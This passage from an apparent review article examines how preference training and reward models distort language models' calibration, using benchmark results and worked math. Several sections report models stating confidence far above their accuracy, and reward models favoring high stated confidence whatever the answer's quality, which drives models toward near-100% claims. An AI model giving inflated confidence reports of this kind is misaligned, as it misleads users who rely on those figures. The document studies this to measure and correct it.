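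The size of the effect depends on $\beta$. With $\beta = 1$ the probability of the first option rises only to 0.70, and with $\beta = 0.1$ it reaches 0.99. As $\beta$ approaches zero, that probability approaches 1. Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, describe how this sharpening builds up during training. PPO and a related algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), limit how far a single update can move the model, but the updates accumulate. An answer with even a slight advantage gains probability with each update, until the model is almost certain of it.

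### What a temperature can and can't undo

Anthropic found in 2022 that a single temperature of 2.5 largely restored the calibration of its preference-trained models on three tests. This temperature has much the same effect on the tilted model. The table starts from three calibrated questions, applies the tilt with $\beta = 0.2$, and then divides the logits by 2.5. The starting probabilities are 0.9, 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02 in the first row, 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 in the second, and 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 in the third.

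| Calibrated probability of the first choice | After the tilt | After a temperature of 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.999 | 0.88 |
| 0.60 | 0.93 | 0.61 |
| 0.40 | 0.59 | 0.39 |

The repair is approximate because the tilt adds $r/\beta$ to each log probability, while a temperature multiplies them all. It works here because the average reward rises with the starting probability, so adding $r/\beta$ has nearly the same effect as multiplying the log probabilities. A smaller $\beta$ would need a higher temperature.

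Some recent models need a temperature much higher than 2.5. *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026) reports tests of Alibaba's Qwen model on medical exam questions. Qwen gave more than 99% confidence on 68.9% of the English questions and was right on 65.6% of those. Fitting a separate temperature for each language removed most of the calibration error. The temperatures were 8.7 for English and 10.9 for Arabic, and for Jais, the other model in the study, they were 3.4 and 5.7. A temperature fitted in one language would therefore still leave the model poorly calibrated in the other.

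A temperature can't repair a tilt towards something unrelated to truth. Imagine that raters reward a firm tone and nothing else, and that a firm answer earns an extra 0.28, again with $\beta = 0.2$. The tilt then multiplies the firm option's odds by about four. Take two questions with two options each:

- On the first, the calibrated probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2, and both options have the same tone. The reward changes nothing, so the model keeps 0.8 on an option that is right 80% of the time.
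- On the second, the calibrated probabilities are 0.5 and 0.5, and one option sounds firmer. Its probability rises to 0.8, but it is right only half the time.

A well-founded answer and a coin toss now have the same probability, 0.8. Any temperature maps both values to the same number, so it can't correct one without spoiling the other. The tilt can also change which option is most likely. If the firmer option starts at 0.4 and its rival at 0.6, the firmer one ends at 0.73. A temperature can't reverse this, because it never changes the order of the options.

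### Choices of what to say

The sharpened probabilities may reflect how the model chooses answers rather than a mistake about the facts. A base model's probability for "B" is a prediction of how a text continues. After preference training, the same number is the rate at which a model optimized for a high score will say "B". If the evidence points to A with 80% probability and to B with 20%, users want to hear A every time, or better still "probably A", rather than B one time in five. On this argument, a model that puts all its probability on A is giving the most helpful answer, and OpenAI's Figure 8 measured a policy for answering as if it were a belief.

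One good reply is that when a question allows only yes or no, and raters care only about whether the answer is true, the probability that the model gives an answer can still match its estimate that the answer is true. If developers rewarded answers to factual questions with a proper scoring rule, the token probabilities would be accurate as well, and anyone with access to them could see the model's confidence without asking for it. The worked example supports only part of this reply, because it shows that raters who care only about truth are not enough and that the reward must also depend on the probability.

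Asking the model for its confidence may not recover a calibrated estimate. A rater's preference for one answer over another doesn't indicate whether 70% would have been a better figure than 90%. A reward model trained on such comparisons is therefore unlikely to make fine quantitative distinctions, and training a model to score well on it gives little reward for accurate confidence figures.

A further objection is that a model that had simply committed to its best answer should give almost no option a middling probability. In the GPT-4 chart, the post-trained model did give such probabilities, and those between 10% and 40% were much closer to the diagonal than those between 60% and 90%. The tilt with a moderate penalty explains this at least roughly, because the resulting probabilities partly reflect the model's estimates and partly its choice of a best answer. In the third question of the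 table, the probabilities after the tilt are 0.59, 0.27, 0.11 and 0.03, against true rates of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, so the first choice is off by 0.19 and the second by only 0.03.

In practice, it matters whether users can still recover the original estimate from a preference-trained model. They can try temperature scaling if they have access to the probabilities, or they can ask the model for the estimate.

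### Stated confidence after preference training

Tian and colleagues tried the second way in 2023. They first confirmed that RLHF generally worsened the calibration of token probabilities in Meta's Llama model with 70 billion parameters. They then used several methods to get confidence estimates from five preference-trained models, including prompts that asked for one, two or four guesses with a probability for each. The idea of asking for several guesses came from psychology research, which found that people become less overconfident when they consider alternatives first.

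The table shows calibration error on SciQ, a set of science exam questions, with answer probabilities estimated from ten samples.

| Model | Answer probability | Stated, one guess | Stated, four guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.256 | 0.234 | 0.065 |
| GPT-4 | 0.219 | 0.201 | 0.056 |
| Claude 1 | 0.216 | 0.265 | 0.151 |
| Claude 2 | 0.181 | 0.204 | 0.048 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 0.266 | 0.196 | 0.105 |

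Asking for a single guess made little difference, and it made both Claude models slightly worse. Asking for four guesses cut the calibration error by about three quarters for GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 2. But stated confidence did not separate right from wrong answers any better than answer probabilities did. Tian and colleagues measured how accurate a model is when it answers only the questions it is most confident about, and on SciQ GPT-4 scored 0.820 with answer probabilities and 0.815 with four guesses. The results were weaker on TruthfulQA, where GPT-4's calibration error with four guesses was still 0.198.

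The comparison with Claude is also slightly biased against the answer probabilities. Tian and colleagues used each company's default sampling settings, and Claude's default discards the least likely text. Samples therefore agree more often, which makes the answer probability look higher than it is.

The same experiments tested confidence expressed in words. The models chose from phrases such as "almost certain" and "likely", which Tian and colleagues converted to numbers using either a survey of what the phrases meant to 123 people or the model's actual accuracy with each phrase on separate questions. On SciQ, GPT-4's error was 0.148 with the survey values and 0.028 with the measured ones. GPT-4 therefore used the phrases fairly consistently but not with the meanings people give them, so a reader who takes them at their usual meaning gets the larger error.

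Later work has found stated confidence less reliable than these results suggest, and its reliability varies a lot with the task. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, tested two model families on the same 100 trivia questions. After they corrected errors in the benchmark, confidence stated alongside the answer had an AUROC of 0.956 for one and 0.937 for the other. Agreement with three further samples scored only 0.765 and 0.790, partly because the models sometimes repeated a mistake in every sample, as one model did for four of its nine errors. The models made only nine and eight errors, so the exact scores are uncertain, but the gap is large.

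Meyer and colleagues also asked about the same answers again, using equivalent prompts with different wording. The stated confidence moved by 0.043 to 0.084 on average, and 4% to 9% of answers crossed a threshold of 0.8. A system that passes answers on when confidence exceeds 0.8 would treat some of them differently because of the prompt's wording.

On harder judgments, a model's stated confidence can stop indicating whether its answer is right. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) describes a test in which six frontier models had to judge an author's age. For five of them, stated confidence was either unrelated to accuracy or tended to be higher when the answer was wrong. Average confidence differed consistently between models, so high confidence mostly indicated which model had answered. This was one narrow task, unlike the trivia on which models do best.

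The wording that models choose when they aren't asked for their confidence is no more dependable. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025), 15.22% of GPT-4o's strongly worded answers were wrong, compared with 39.15% for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model and 49.04% for the 8-billion-parameter one. The Llama models were about equally accurate at every strength of wording, so their wording didn't help readers judge which answers were right. GPT-4o was slightly more accurate when its wording was strong, but its error rate on those answers was 11% in English and 18% in Mandarin.

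### More confidence in the model's own answers

The format of a conversation also raises a model's confidence. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) showed models a question and an answer, and varied only whether the answer appeared in the assistant's turn, as if the model had written it, or in the user's message. They then measured confidence as the probability of "true" (Kadavath and colleagues' P(True)), as a percentage, and as one of seven phrases from "very low" to "very high".

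The experiment used MMLU and asked six open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families about each of the four options separately. Every model was more confident when the answer appeared in its own turn than when it appeared in the user's message. The average increase was 15.8 percentage points for P(True), 18.1 for percentages and 26.8 for phrases, and expected calibration error rose by 9.8, 17.9 and 26.1 points respectively. Only one option can be correct, so a model's confidences in the four should add up to 100%. They added up to between about 198% and 315% with the answers in the assistant's turn, depending on how the question was asked, and 135% to 243% with the answers in the user's message.

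The effect varied widely between models. When models stated their confidence as percentages, the expected calibration error of Qwen3 30B rose by 0.347, while that of Llama 3.1 70B rose by only 0.020, which could be due to chance. The effect also appeared on school mathematics, on TruthfulQA and on MMLU questions without options. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 showed it too. Its confidence rose by 7.6 points when measured with P(True), 11.2 when stated as percentages and 22.2 when stated in phrases.

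Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues call this an "ownership bias" and explain it as a kind of self-consistency, in which the model treats having given an answer as a sign that it was sure. Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users, would have had the opposite effect. The experiment doesn't quite isolate ownership, because three of the four options were wrong and the model would usually not have chosen them itself. For percentages, the wording also changed from "the answer" to "your answer". The experiment does clearly show that the position of an answer in the conversation affects the confidence a model reports.

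Users can apply the proposed remedy themselves by pasting the model's answer into a new message and asking how likely it is to be right. This reduced overconfidence and brought calibration closer to that of the base models without retraining, but it does not remove the cause.

These results also limit what can be concluded from Tian and colleagues' findings. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues made models rate every option, stated percentages were far worse calibrated than P(True). For Llama 3.1 70B in a chat format, the error was 0.414 for stated percentages and 0.113 for P(True). Tian and colleagues asked models only about their own answers. A model can judge its own best guess fairly accurately and still give high percentages to wrong answers that someone else places in its turn.

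### Reward models that favor confident answers

Reward models may be one reason why stated confidence is high. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) asked two open models, each before and after preference training, to rate their confidence from 0 to 10 on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. The scores were spread out before preference training, but afterwards most were near the top of the scale.

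Leng and colleagues then tested whether reward models cause this. They took RewardBench, a collection of paired responses in which one is known to be better, and attached a random confidence score to each response. A high score was a whole number from 7 to 10 and a low one from 0 to 3. The reward models saw the pairs in four versions:

- the original responses with no score;
- the better response with a low score against the worse one with a high score;
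- the better response against itself, once with a high and once with a low score;
- the worse response against itself in the same way.

Without scores, the reward models mostly preferred the better response. When two copies of the same response differed only in the score, they consistently preferred the copy with the higher score, even when the response was the worse of its pair. They also preferred the worse response much more often when it had a high score. The scores were random, so this preference for high scores is a clear bias.

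To see how this bias affects training, Leng and colleagues ran PPO on Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. The table gives Llama's results on CommonsenseQA when it answered directly, with ECE and AUROC computed from its stated confidence.

| Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning only | 0.718 | 0.208 | 0.589 |
| Ordinary PPO | 0.764 | 0.173 | 0.582 |
| PPO with prompts that ask for confidence | 0.775 | 0.222 | 0.511 |
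| PPO-M | 0.771 | 0.121 | 0.557 |
| PPO-C | 0.770 | 0.046 | 0.584 |

In Leng and colleagues' figures for Llama, ordinary PPO had a lower ECE than instruction tuning alone in 9 of 12 comparisons, as in the table, although they write that it worsened calibration. ECE probably fell because accuracy rose by almost five points while average confidence rose by only about one. When a model is overconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE, which gives about 93% before PPO and 94% after.

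The third row is better evidence for the bias. In this version, some training prompts asked for a confidence score, and the ordinary reward model rated the whole response, including that score. Accuracy plus ECE comes to 0.997, so the model's stated confidence must have been near 100% almost every time, and its AUROC fell close to chance. On school mathematics the sum was exactly 1 and the AUROC 0.5, as they would be if the stated confidence were always 100%. A biased reward model therefore does the most damage when it rates the confidence score directly during training.

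The two remedies in the last rows change how confidence affects the reward. PPO-M (PPO with calibrated reward modeling) retrains the reward model on responses with random confidence scores attached, so that it favors a high score on the better response and a low score on the worse one. The method needs no answer key because it uses the existing preference labels.

PPO-C leaves the reward model alone and adjusts the reward during training. It removes the confidence score from the response, has the reward model score the rest as $\hat r$, and keeps a running average $\Delta r$ of past rewards. The final reward is

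$$r = \hat r + w\,(\hat r - \Delta r)(s - 0.5),$$

where $s$ is the stated confidence between 0 and 1 and $w$ is 2. Suppose the running average is 1. A response that scores 2 earns 2.8 with 90% confidence and 1.4 with 20%. A response that scores 0 earns −0.8 with 90% confidence and 0.6 with 20%. High confidence therefore pays on better-than-average responses and costs on worse ones.

Both methods reduced ECE and kept most of PPO's gains in conversation. On MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn dialogue, Llama scored 7.34 before PPO, 8.00 after ordinary PPO, 8.05 with PPO-M and 7.87 with PPO-C. But in the table, AUROC with PPO-C is almost the same as after ordinary PPO, and with PPO-M it is lower. On SciQ, AUROC fell from 0.651 after ordinary PPO to 0.612 with PPO-M and 0.589 with PPO-C. On these two tests, the models became less overconfident on average, but their confidence did not become noticeably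 better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

The PPO-C reward is linear in $s$, so a model maximizes it by stating 100% when its expected score is above average and 0% when its expected score is below average. The reward is therefore not a proper scoring rule, and enough training would favor extreme statements over accurate ones. Both methods also use the reward model's quality scores in place of correctness, so they inherit the reward model's mistakes.

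### Which stage does the damage

All this assumes that preference training causes the calibration loss, and researchers disagree about that. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023) attribute the loss to instruction tuning in *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*. They trained Meta's LLaMA 7B further and measured ECE on general text, the names in Wikipedia passages, and MMLU. Instruction tuning weakened calibration on all three, and more so as training went on.

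Alpaca, a set of 52,000 examples that GPT-3 generated from 175 human-written tasks, harmed calibration the most. OpenAssistant, a smaller collection written by volunteers, did less harm, even when the researchers trained on equal amounts of both. Zhu and colleagues attribute the difference to Alpaca's less varied responses, which cluster around similar content. Log loss still rewards accurate probabilities, but only for the text in the training set, so a narrow set can teach the model to be confident about a narrow style.

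They then applied RLHF to the model they had tuned on Alpaca, using responses that GPT-4 had ranked. Calibration error did not rise significantly over three passes through the data. This is limited evidence that RLHF preserves calibration, because the model's calibration had already worsened before RLHF and because they used LoRA to save computing power. LoRA leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small number of added ones. In their own instruction-tuning experiments, it had kept calibration almost intact, with changes often around 0.001 per pass.

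*Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) also finds that instruction tuning can harm calibration, and links the loss to the model's internal representations of its prompts. Fine-tuning can make these representations less varied, and the paper gives theoretical reasons why this reduces both accuracy and calibration on unfamiliar questions.

Tests that compare successive versions of the same model point more to preference training. Nakkiran and colleagues compared the base version of Mistral 7B with an instruction-tuned version and a third version that was instruction-tuned and then trained with DPO (direct preference optimization). DPO trains the model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward model. For each question they drew 50 answers and grouped those with the same meaning, so that "Paris" and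 "It's Paris" counted as one. They used the largest group's share of the answers as the model's confidence. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated.

The same paper reports more than 650 evaluations of models from four families. Base models that answered directly were nearly always well calibrated, while many post-trained models were overconfident. On mathematics, base models that reasoned step by step were underconfident, because their most common answer was usually right even when it made up only a modest share of the 50 answers. Step-by-step reasoning can therefore disturb calibration even without preference training.

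Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, attribute the calibration loss to what they call preference collapse. If 70% of people prefer one answer to another, a model that reflected their preferences accurately would choose it about 70% of the time when given only those two. Preference-trained models choose it more often than that, and this tendency carries over to how they choose among the letters of a multiple-choice question.

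The exaggeration at the KL optimum can be large. A reward model usually learns from pairs by a loss that sets the log odds of preference equal to the difference in reward, so a 70% preference corresponds to a reward difference of $\ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85$. If the starting model gives the two answers equal probability, the tilt makes the odds $e^{0.85/\beta}$. With $\beta = 1$ the preferred answer gets 70%, and with $\beta = 0.2$ it gets about 99%. Any $\beta$ below 1 exaggerates a majority preference in this setting.

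Xiao and colleagues trained several preference-trained models further with log loss, on questions and answers from a particular subject. This reduced the models' ECE from between 14.22% and 20.10% to between 2.39% and 6.51%. Xie and colleagues trained copies of Qwen3 4B, which had already been through reinforcement learning, on the same data with supervised training, GRPO or DPO. Supervised training lowered the average ECE on seven tasks from 0.163 to 0.034 and raised the AUROC from 0.806 to 0.879, while GRPO and DPO made the model's confidence less reliable.

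Xie and colleagues trained their models on very different examples from those of Zhu and colleagues, so the two results don't conflict as directly as they seem to. Alpaca, which Zhu and colleagues used, teaches a model to imitate an assistant's replies. Xie and colleagues trained on the tasks they later tested, and included examples in which the model judged whether its own answer was correct. Log loss on such labels directly rewards accurate confidence, much as Anthropic's P(IK) training did. The result from Xie and colleagues shows that supervised training can restore calibration when the examples indicate which answers are correct, but not that ordinary instruction tuning is harmless.

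Most comparisons of commercial-grade open models can't isolate the effect of preference training, because developers usually release only the base model and the finished one. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared the expected calibration error (ECE) of such pairs on MMLU. They tested each finished model both with a plain prompt and with its chat template, the markers that divide a conversation into turns.

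| Model | Base | Finished, plain prompt | Finished, chat template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

On average, post-training added 13.1 points of calibration error and the chat template another 2.7. Because the error rose when the models were prompted in the conversational format they were trained for, the mismatch between a finished model and a bare exam prompt explains little of the loss in these models. The paper calls the finished models "instruction-tuned", but this includes everything the developers did after pre-training, so the figures don't separate the effect of instruction tuning from that of preference training.

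The figures also aren't comparable with GPT-4's 0.074. The paper describes counting all four options, as OpenAI did, but that method would give a model that was always certain and right 58% of the time only about half the 0.421 reported for Gemma 3 4B. The reported figure fits a count of the chosen option only.

The effect of post-training on calibration varies widely between developers. Post-training alone added 0.02 to the calibration error of Llama 3.1 70B and 0.32 to that of Gemma 3 4B. Xie and colleagues found a similar spread among finished models. On four classification tasks, GLM-4 9B, from the Chinese company Zhipu, had ECEs between 0.016 and 0.086, while Gemma 3 4B had ECEs between 0.154 and 0.357. Neither the base model's calibration nor whether it was post-trained predicts the final model's calibration well, so the details of each developer's recipe must matter a lot.

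## From calibration curves to counts of wrong answers and abstentions, 2023 to 2025

After the GPT-4 report, Anthropic and OpenAI mostly measured factual reliability by asking finished models obscure questions and counting the correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions. These counts show how often a model misinforms people, which a calibration curve for multiple-choice letters does not. But they reveal much less about whether the model's confidence is accurate.

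### Anthropic's counts for Claude 2.1 and Claude 3

Anthropic released Claude 2.1, an update to Claude 2, in November 2023. The *Claude 2.1 Model Card Appendix* describes honesty tests that used 150 open-ended factual questions, many of them so hard that Anthropic did not expect a language model to know the answers. Anthropic graded false answers and admissions of ignorance separately, because grading only for correctness would have treated them alike. For example, naming the wrong city as Bolivia's fifth most populous counted as incorrect, and replying "I'm not sure" counted as uncertain.

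Anthropic's *Introducing Claude 2.1* (2023) reported half as many false statements as with Claude 2.0, and explained that the new version was much more likely to decline than to give wrong information. Claude 2.1 was not a new base model, so the improvement probably came from further post-training rather than new knowledge. This is consistent with the GPT-4 charts, because a model can learn to decline more often while its token probabilities stay too extreme.

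A model can also halve its false statements by declining questions indiscriminately, but it then gives fewer correct answers too. Anthropic checked for this in its next release, the Claude 3 family of March 2024. *Model Card Claude 3* describes about 60 easy questions that the company used to test whether its models declined too often. All the models answered nearly every question correctly.

The harder tests were 100Q Hard, a set of 100 obscure questions, and Multi-factual, a set of questions with several parts each. For each test, Anthropic tracked the percentages of correct, incorrect and "unsure" answers. An answer counted as unsure if the model said it did not know, answered no part of the question and did not contradict the reference answer.

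Claude 3 Opus, the largest model in its family, answered 46.5% of 100Q Hard correctly, almost twice as many as Claude 2.1. On Multi-factual it scored 62.8%, against 43.8% for Claude 2.1, with about half as many wrong answers. The comparison on 100Q Hard favored the newer model because Anthropic had picked those questions to draw dubious answers from the Claude 2 family. Anthropic has since replaced all of these models.

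A model can give fewer wrong answers without getting better at recognizing what it doesn't know. If a model never declines and its correct answers rise from 24 to 46 out of 100, its wrong answers fall from 76 to 54 because it knows more. Anthropic acknowledged that a model that often says it doesn't know will make fewer mistakes but will also hold back some correct answers. The company's ideal was a model that answers everything it knows and declines the rest, but it did not say how many lost correct answers one avoided mistake is worth.

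### What a grading rule rewards

A grading rule sets that exchange rate. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs $k$ points and an abstention earns 0. If the model's chance of being right is $p$, its average score for answering is

$$p - k(1 - p),$$

which is above zero only when

$$p > \frac{k}{1+k}.$$

With $k = 0$, as in an ordinary exam, a model should always guess. With $k = 1$ it should answer only when it is more than 50% sure, with $k = 3$ only above 75%, and with $k = 9$ only above 90%. A well-calibrated model can follow such a rule exactly, but an overconfident one will answer too often.

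The net score, the case $k = 1$, is the number of correct answers minus the number of wrong ones. According to the third-party summary *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a 2026 Anthropic system card used it as the key metric for factual tests. But the net score does not measure calibration. On 100 questions, a model with 70 right and 30 wrong answers scores 40, and so does a model with 40 right answers and 60 abstentions.

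The same knowledge could even produce both results. Suppose a model is correctly certain of 40 answers and has a 50% chance of being right on each of the other 60. If it answers everything, it will get about 70 right and 30 wrong. If it declines the 60 doubtful questions, it will get 40 right and none wrong. At $k = 1$, guesses add nothing to the score on average, so both strategies score about 40. With no penalty, answering everything would score about 70 and declining the doubtful questions 40. At $k = 3$, the scores would be about −20 and 40.

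The score also doesn't depend on any confidence the model states. If the model with 70 right answers states 70% confidence in every answer, it is perfectly calibrated. If it states 99% in every answer, its expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.29, but it scores 40 in both cases.

There is an exact connection between net scores and the Brier score, though, and it shows how much a single penalty leaves out. Write $t$ for the threshold $k/(1+k)$ and divide every score by $1 + k$. A correct answer then earns $1 - t$ and a wrong one $-t$, or $y - t$ in both cases if $y$ is 1 for correct and 0 for wrong. A model with confidence $p$ answers whenever $t$ is below $p$. Adding up its scores over every possible threshold gives

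$$\int_0^p (y - t)\,dt = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\,y - (p - y)^2\,\right],$$

and $(p - y)^2$ is the squared error that the Brier score averages. The Brier score therefore amounts to grading the model at all penalties at once. A net score uses only one of them, so it detects a wrong probability only if the error moves the model across that one threshold. A model that is 99% confident where it should be 70% confident loses nothing at $k = 1$, but at $k = 9$ it answers questions that it should decline.

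### SimpleQA's counts

In October 2024, OpenAI released SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions, such as who received a particular engineering award in 2010. According to *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024), OpenAI's trainers wrote each question to have one answer that would not change over time. They kept a question only if at least one of four responses from OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, was wrong, and if a second trainer independently reached the same answer as the first. A third trainer answered a sample of 1,000 questions, from which Wei and colleagues estimated that about 3% of the questions were faulty.

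A ChatGPT model graded each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. Responses that contained the right answer were graded correct and those that contradicted it were graded incorrect, even if they were hedged, so "It may be James, but I'm not certain" got the same grade as "James".

The table shows the results in percent. I have added the net score in the last column.

| Model | Correct | Not attempted | Wrong | F-score | Net score |
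|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 5.1 | 75.3 | 19.6 | 8.2 | −14.5 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 5.7 | 75.0 | 19.3 | 9.2 | −13.6 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 23.5 | 39.6 | 36.9 | 29.3 | −13.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28.9 | 35.0 | 36.1 | 35.0 | −7.2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 8.6 | 0.9 | 90.5 | 8.6 | −81.9 |
| GPT-4o | 38.2 | 1.0 | 60.8 | 38.4 | −22.6 |
| o1-mini | 8.1 | 28.5 | 63.4 | 9.4 | −55.3 |
| o1-preview | 42.7 | 9.2 | 48.1 | 44.8 | −5.4 |

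GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini almost never declined to answer, while the two smallest Claude 3 models each declined three quarters of the questions. Claude 3 Haiku has a higher net score than GPT-4o, although GPT-4o answered more than seven times as many questions correctly. A program that replied "I don't know" to every question would score 0, which is higher than the net scores of all eight models.

None of the eight models was right on more than 47% of the questions it attempted. A calibrated model maximizing its net score would have attempted only questions on which it was more than 50% sure, and would have been right on more than half of them. All eight therefore answered some questions they should have declined under that rule. But OpenAI hadn't told them about a penalty, so we can't tell from this whether they were overconfident or willing to guess. Frequent abstention doesn't prove good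 judgment, since Claude 3 Haiku declined 75% of the questions and still got about four in five of the rest wrong.

The F-score, the paper's single-number summary, combines the share of all questions answered correctly with the share of attempted questions answered correctly. Wei and colleagues warn that it rewards a model for guessing whenever it is at least 50% sure. The incentive to guess is in fact stronger than that. With $c$ correct answers, $i$ incorrect ones and $n$ abstentions, the F-score is $2c/(2c + 2i + n)$. Repeating their calculation for a guess with any probability $q$ of being right shows that guessing pays when

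$$q > \frac{c}{2c + 2i + n + 1},$$

which is almost exactly half the model's current F-score. GPT-4o, with an F-score of 38.4%, could therefore raise it with guesses that had only a 20% chance of being right.

As an alternative, the paper proposes the penalty rule derived above, in which each user sets the penalty. At a penalty of 9, a model needs to be right on at least 90% of the questions it attempts to earn a positive score, and none of the models came close to that accuracy.

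### Stated confidence and repeated answers on SimpleQA

Wei and colleagues also measured calibration directly, in two ways. They asked each model for its best guess and a confidence between 0% and 100%, sorted the answers into 15 equal-width bins, and compared confidence with accuracy. They also asked each question 100 times at a temperature of 1, used the most frequent answer's share of the responses as the model's confidence, and sorted the results into 30 bins with equal numbers of answers.

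The models' accuracy rose with their stated confidence but was consistently well below it. GPT-4o was better calibrated than the smaller GPT-4o mini, and o1-preview was better calibrated than the smaller o1-mini.

The ranking by size was the same when the researchers used answer frequency. Accuracy increased with frequency for every model. o1-preview, which had been through extensive post-training, produced a given answer about as often as that answer was right, yet it overstated its confidence when asked. Tian and colleagues found the reverse for GPT-4 on trivia, where stated confidence was the better calibrated signal.

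The way Wei and colleagues grouped answers may have made o1-preview look better calibrated. They matched answers as strings of text, so "October 23, 2018" and "23 October 2018" would count as different answers, and about a third of the reference answers are dates. Splitting one answer into several lowers its frequency, which makes a model look less confident than it is. The two charts also come without a calibration error, so readers can only estimate the size of the gap by eye.

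*Chinese SimpleQA* (2024) repeated the stated-confidence test with Chinese questions. Calibration improved with size among Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, from 3 billion to 72 billion parameters. Every model tested was overconfident when it stated a confidence above 50%.

Asking for a best guess leaves the model little room to abstain, so the charts, unlike the table, include guesses on questions it would normally have declined. These guesses could be used to check whether the declined questions were the ones the model would have got wrong, but Wei and colleagues did not report that comparison.

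### Calibration error on Humanity's Last Exam

In January 2025 the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and Scale AI, a data company, released a much harder test and reported a calibration figure for every model they tested. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes the test's 2,500 questions, which nearly 1,000 experts wrote on over a hundred subjects. *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, in 2026.

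The prompt, which follows SimpleQA's approach, asks the model for an explanation, an answer and a confidence between 0% and 100%. Another model, OpenAI's o3-mini, compares the answer with the key and extracts the confidence. If the response contains no confidence, o3-mini records 100%.

The calibration error is a root mean square (RMS). *TCSAlgBench* (2026), a test of computer-science proofs that borrows the measure, writes it as

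$$\text{RMSCE} = \sqrt{\sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{|B_k|}{N}\,\bigl(\text{acc}(B_k) - \text{conf}(B_k)\bigr)^2},$$

where $B_k$ is now the set of answers in bin $k$. Squaring gives large gaps more weight, so the result is never smaller than the ECE for the same bins. For the worked example in the first section, which had an ECE of 0.06, the RMS error is 0.077.

The first results ranged from 73% to 89%. The latest available figures come from Scale AI's table of 18 February 2026, which the encyclopedia article *Humanity's Last Exam* reproduces. Developers have released newer models since then. The last column of the table below shows the error each model would have if it stated 100% confidence in every answer, which is 100% minus its accuracy.

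| Model | Table | Accuracy (%) | Calibration error (%) | Error if always 100% sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2025 paper | 2.7 | 89 | 97.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2025 paper | 4.1 | 84 | 95.9 |
| o1 | 2025 paper | 8.0 | 83 | 92.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2025 paper | 8.5 | 73 | 91.5 |
| o3-mini (high) | 2025 paper | 13.4 | 80 | 86.6 |
| Kimi K2.5 | February 2026 | 24.4 | 67 | 75.6 |
| GPT-5 Pro | February 2026 | 31.6 | 49 | 68.4 |
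| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 34.4 | 46 | 65.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | February 2026 | 45.9 | 50 | 54.1 |

GPT-4o's root-mean-square calibration error of 89% means that it was nearly always confident in its answers and nearly always wrong. The gap between confidence and accuracy in a bin can't exceed 1, so its ECE must have been at least 0.89 squared, or 0.79. If it was overconfident in every bin, its average stated confidence was between 82% and 92%.

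Much of the later improvement comes from accuracy. If a model always claims to be certain, its calibration error falls as it gets more questions right, even if it becomes no better at judging its answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was the most accurate model in the table, but its calibration error was only four points lower than if it had always claimed certainty. For Claude Opus 4.6, which was less accurate, the difference was almost 20 points, so it seems to have expressed considerably more doubt, at least on average.

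Other tests also found that more accurate models were not always better calibrated. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used the Brier score to evaluate the stated confidence of 15 frontier models. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and several reasonably accurate models scored worse than a baseline that answered at random with calibrated confidence.

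The exam also exaggerates models' overconfidence because contributors submitted questions that current models had failed. Phan and colleagues logged over 70,000 attempts and passed about 13,000 questions on to human reviewers. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model answers 1,000 questions with 80% confidence and gets 200 wrong. If a test keeps only those 200, the model will have 80% confidence on questions it has just failed and will look badly overconfident, even though it was perfectly calibrated on the full 1,000.

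The effect should be strongest for the models used in the filter, which include GPT-4o, o1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The three models with the lowest errors in the 2025 paper were indeed not used in it. But neither was Grok 2, which had an error of 87%, so the filter is at most part of the explanation.

Task difficulty has a similar effect. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and Bien, 2026) reports a preregistered study in which models were overconfident on average, most of all on hard tasks, but underconfident on the easiest ones. Calibration error measured on some of the hardest questions available is therefore a poor predictor of a model's calibration on ordinary ones.

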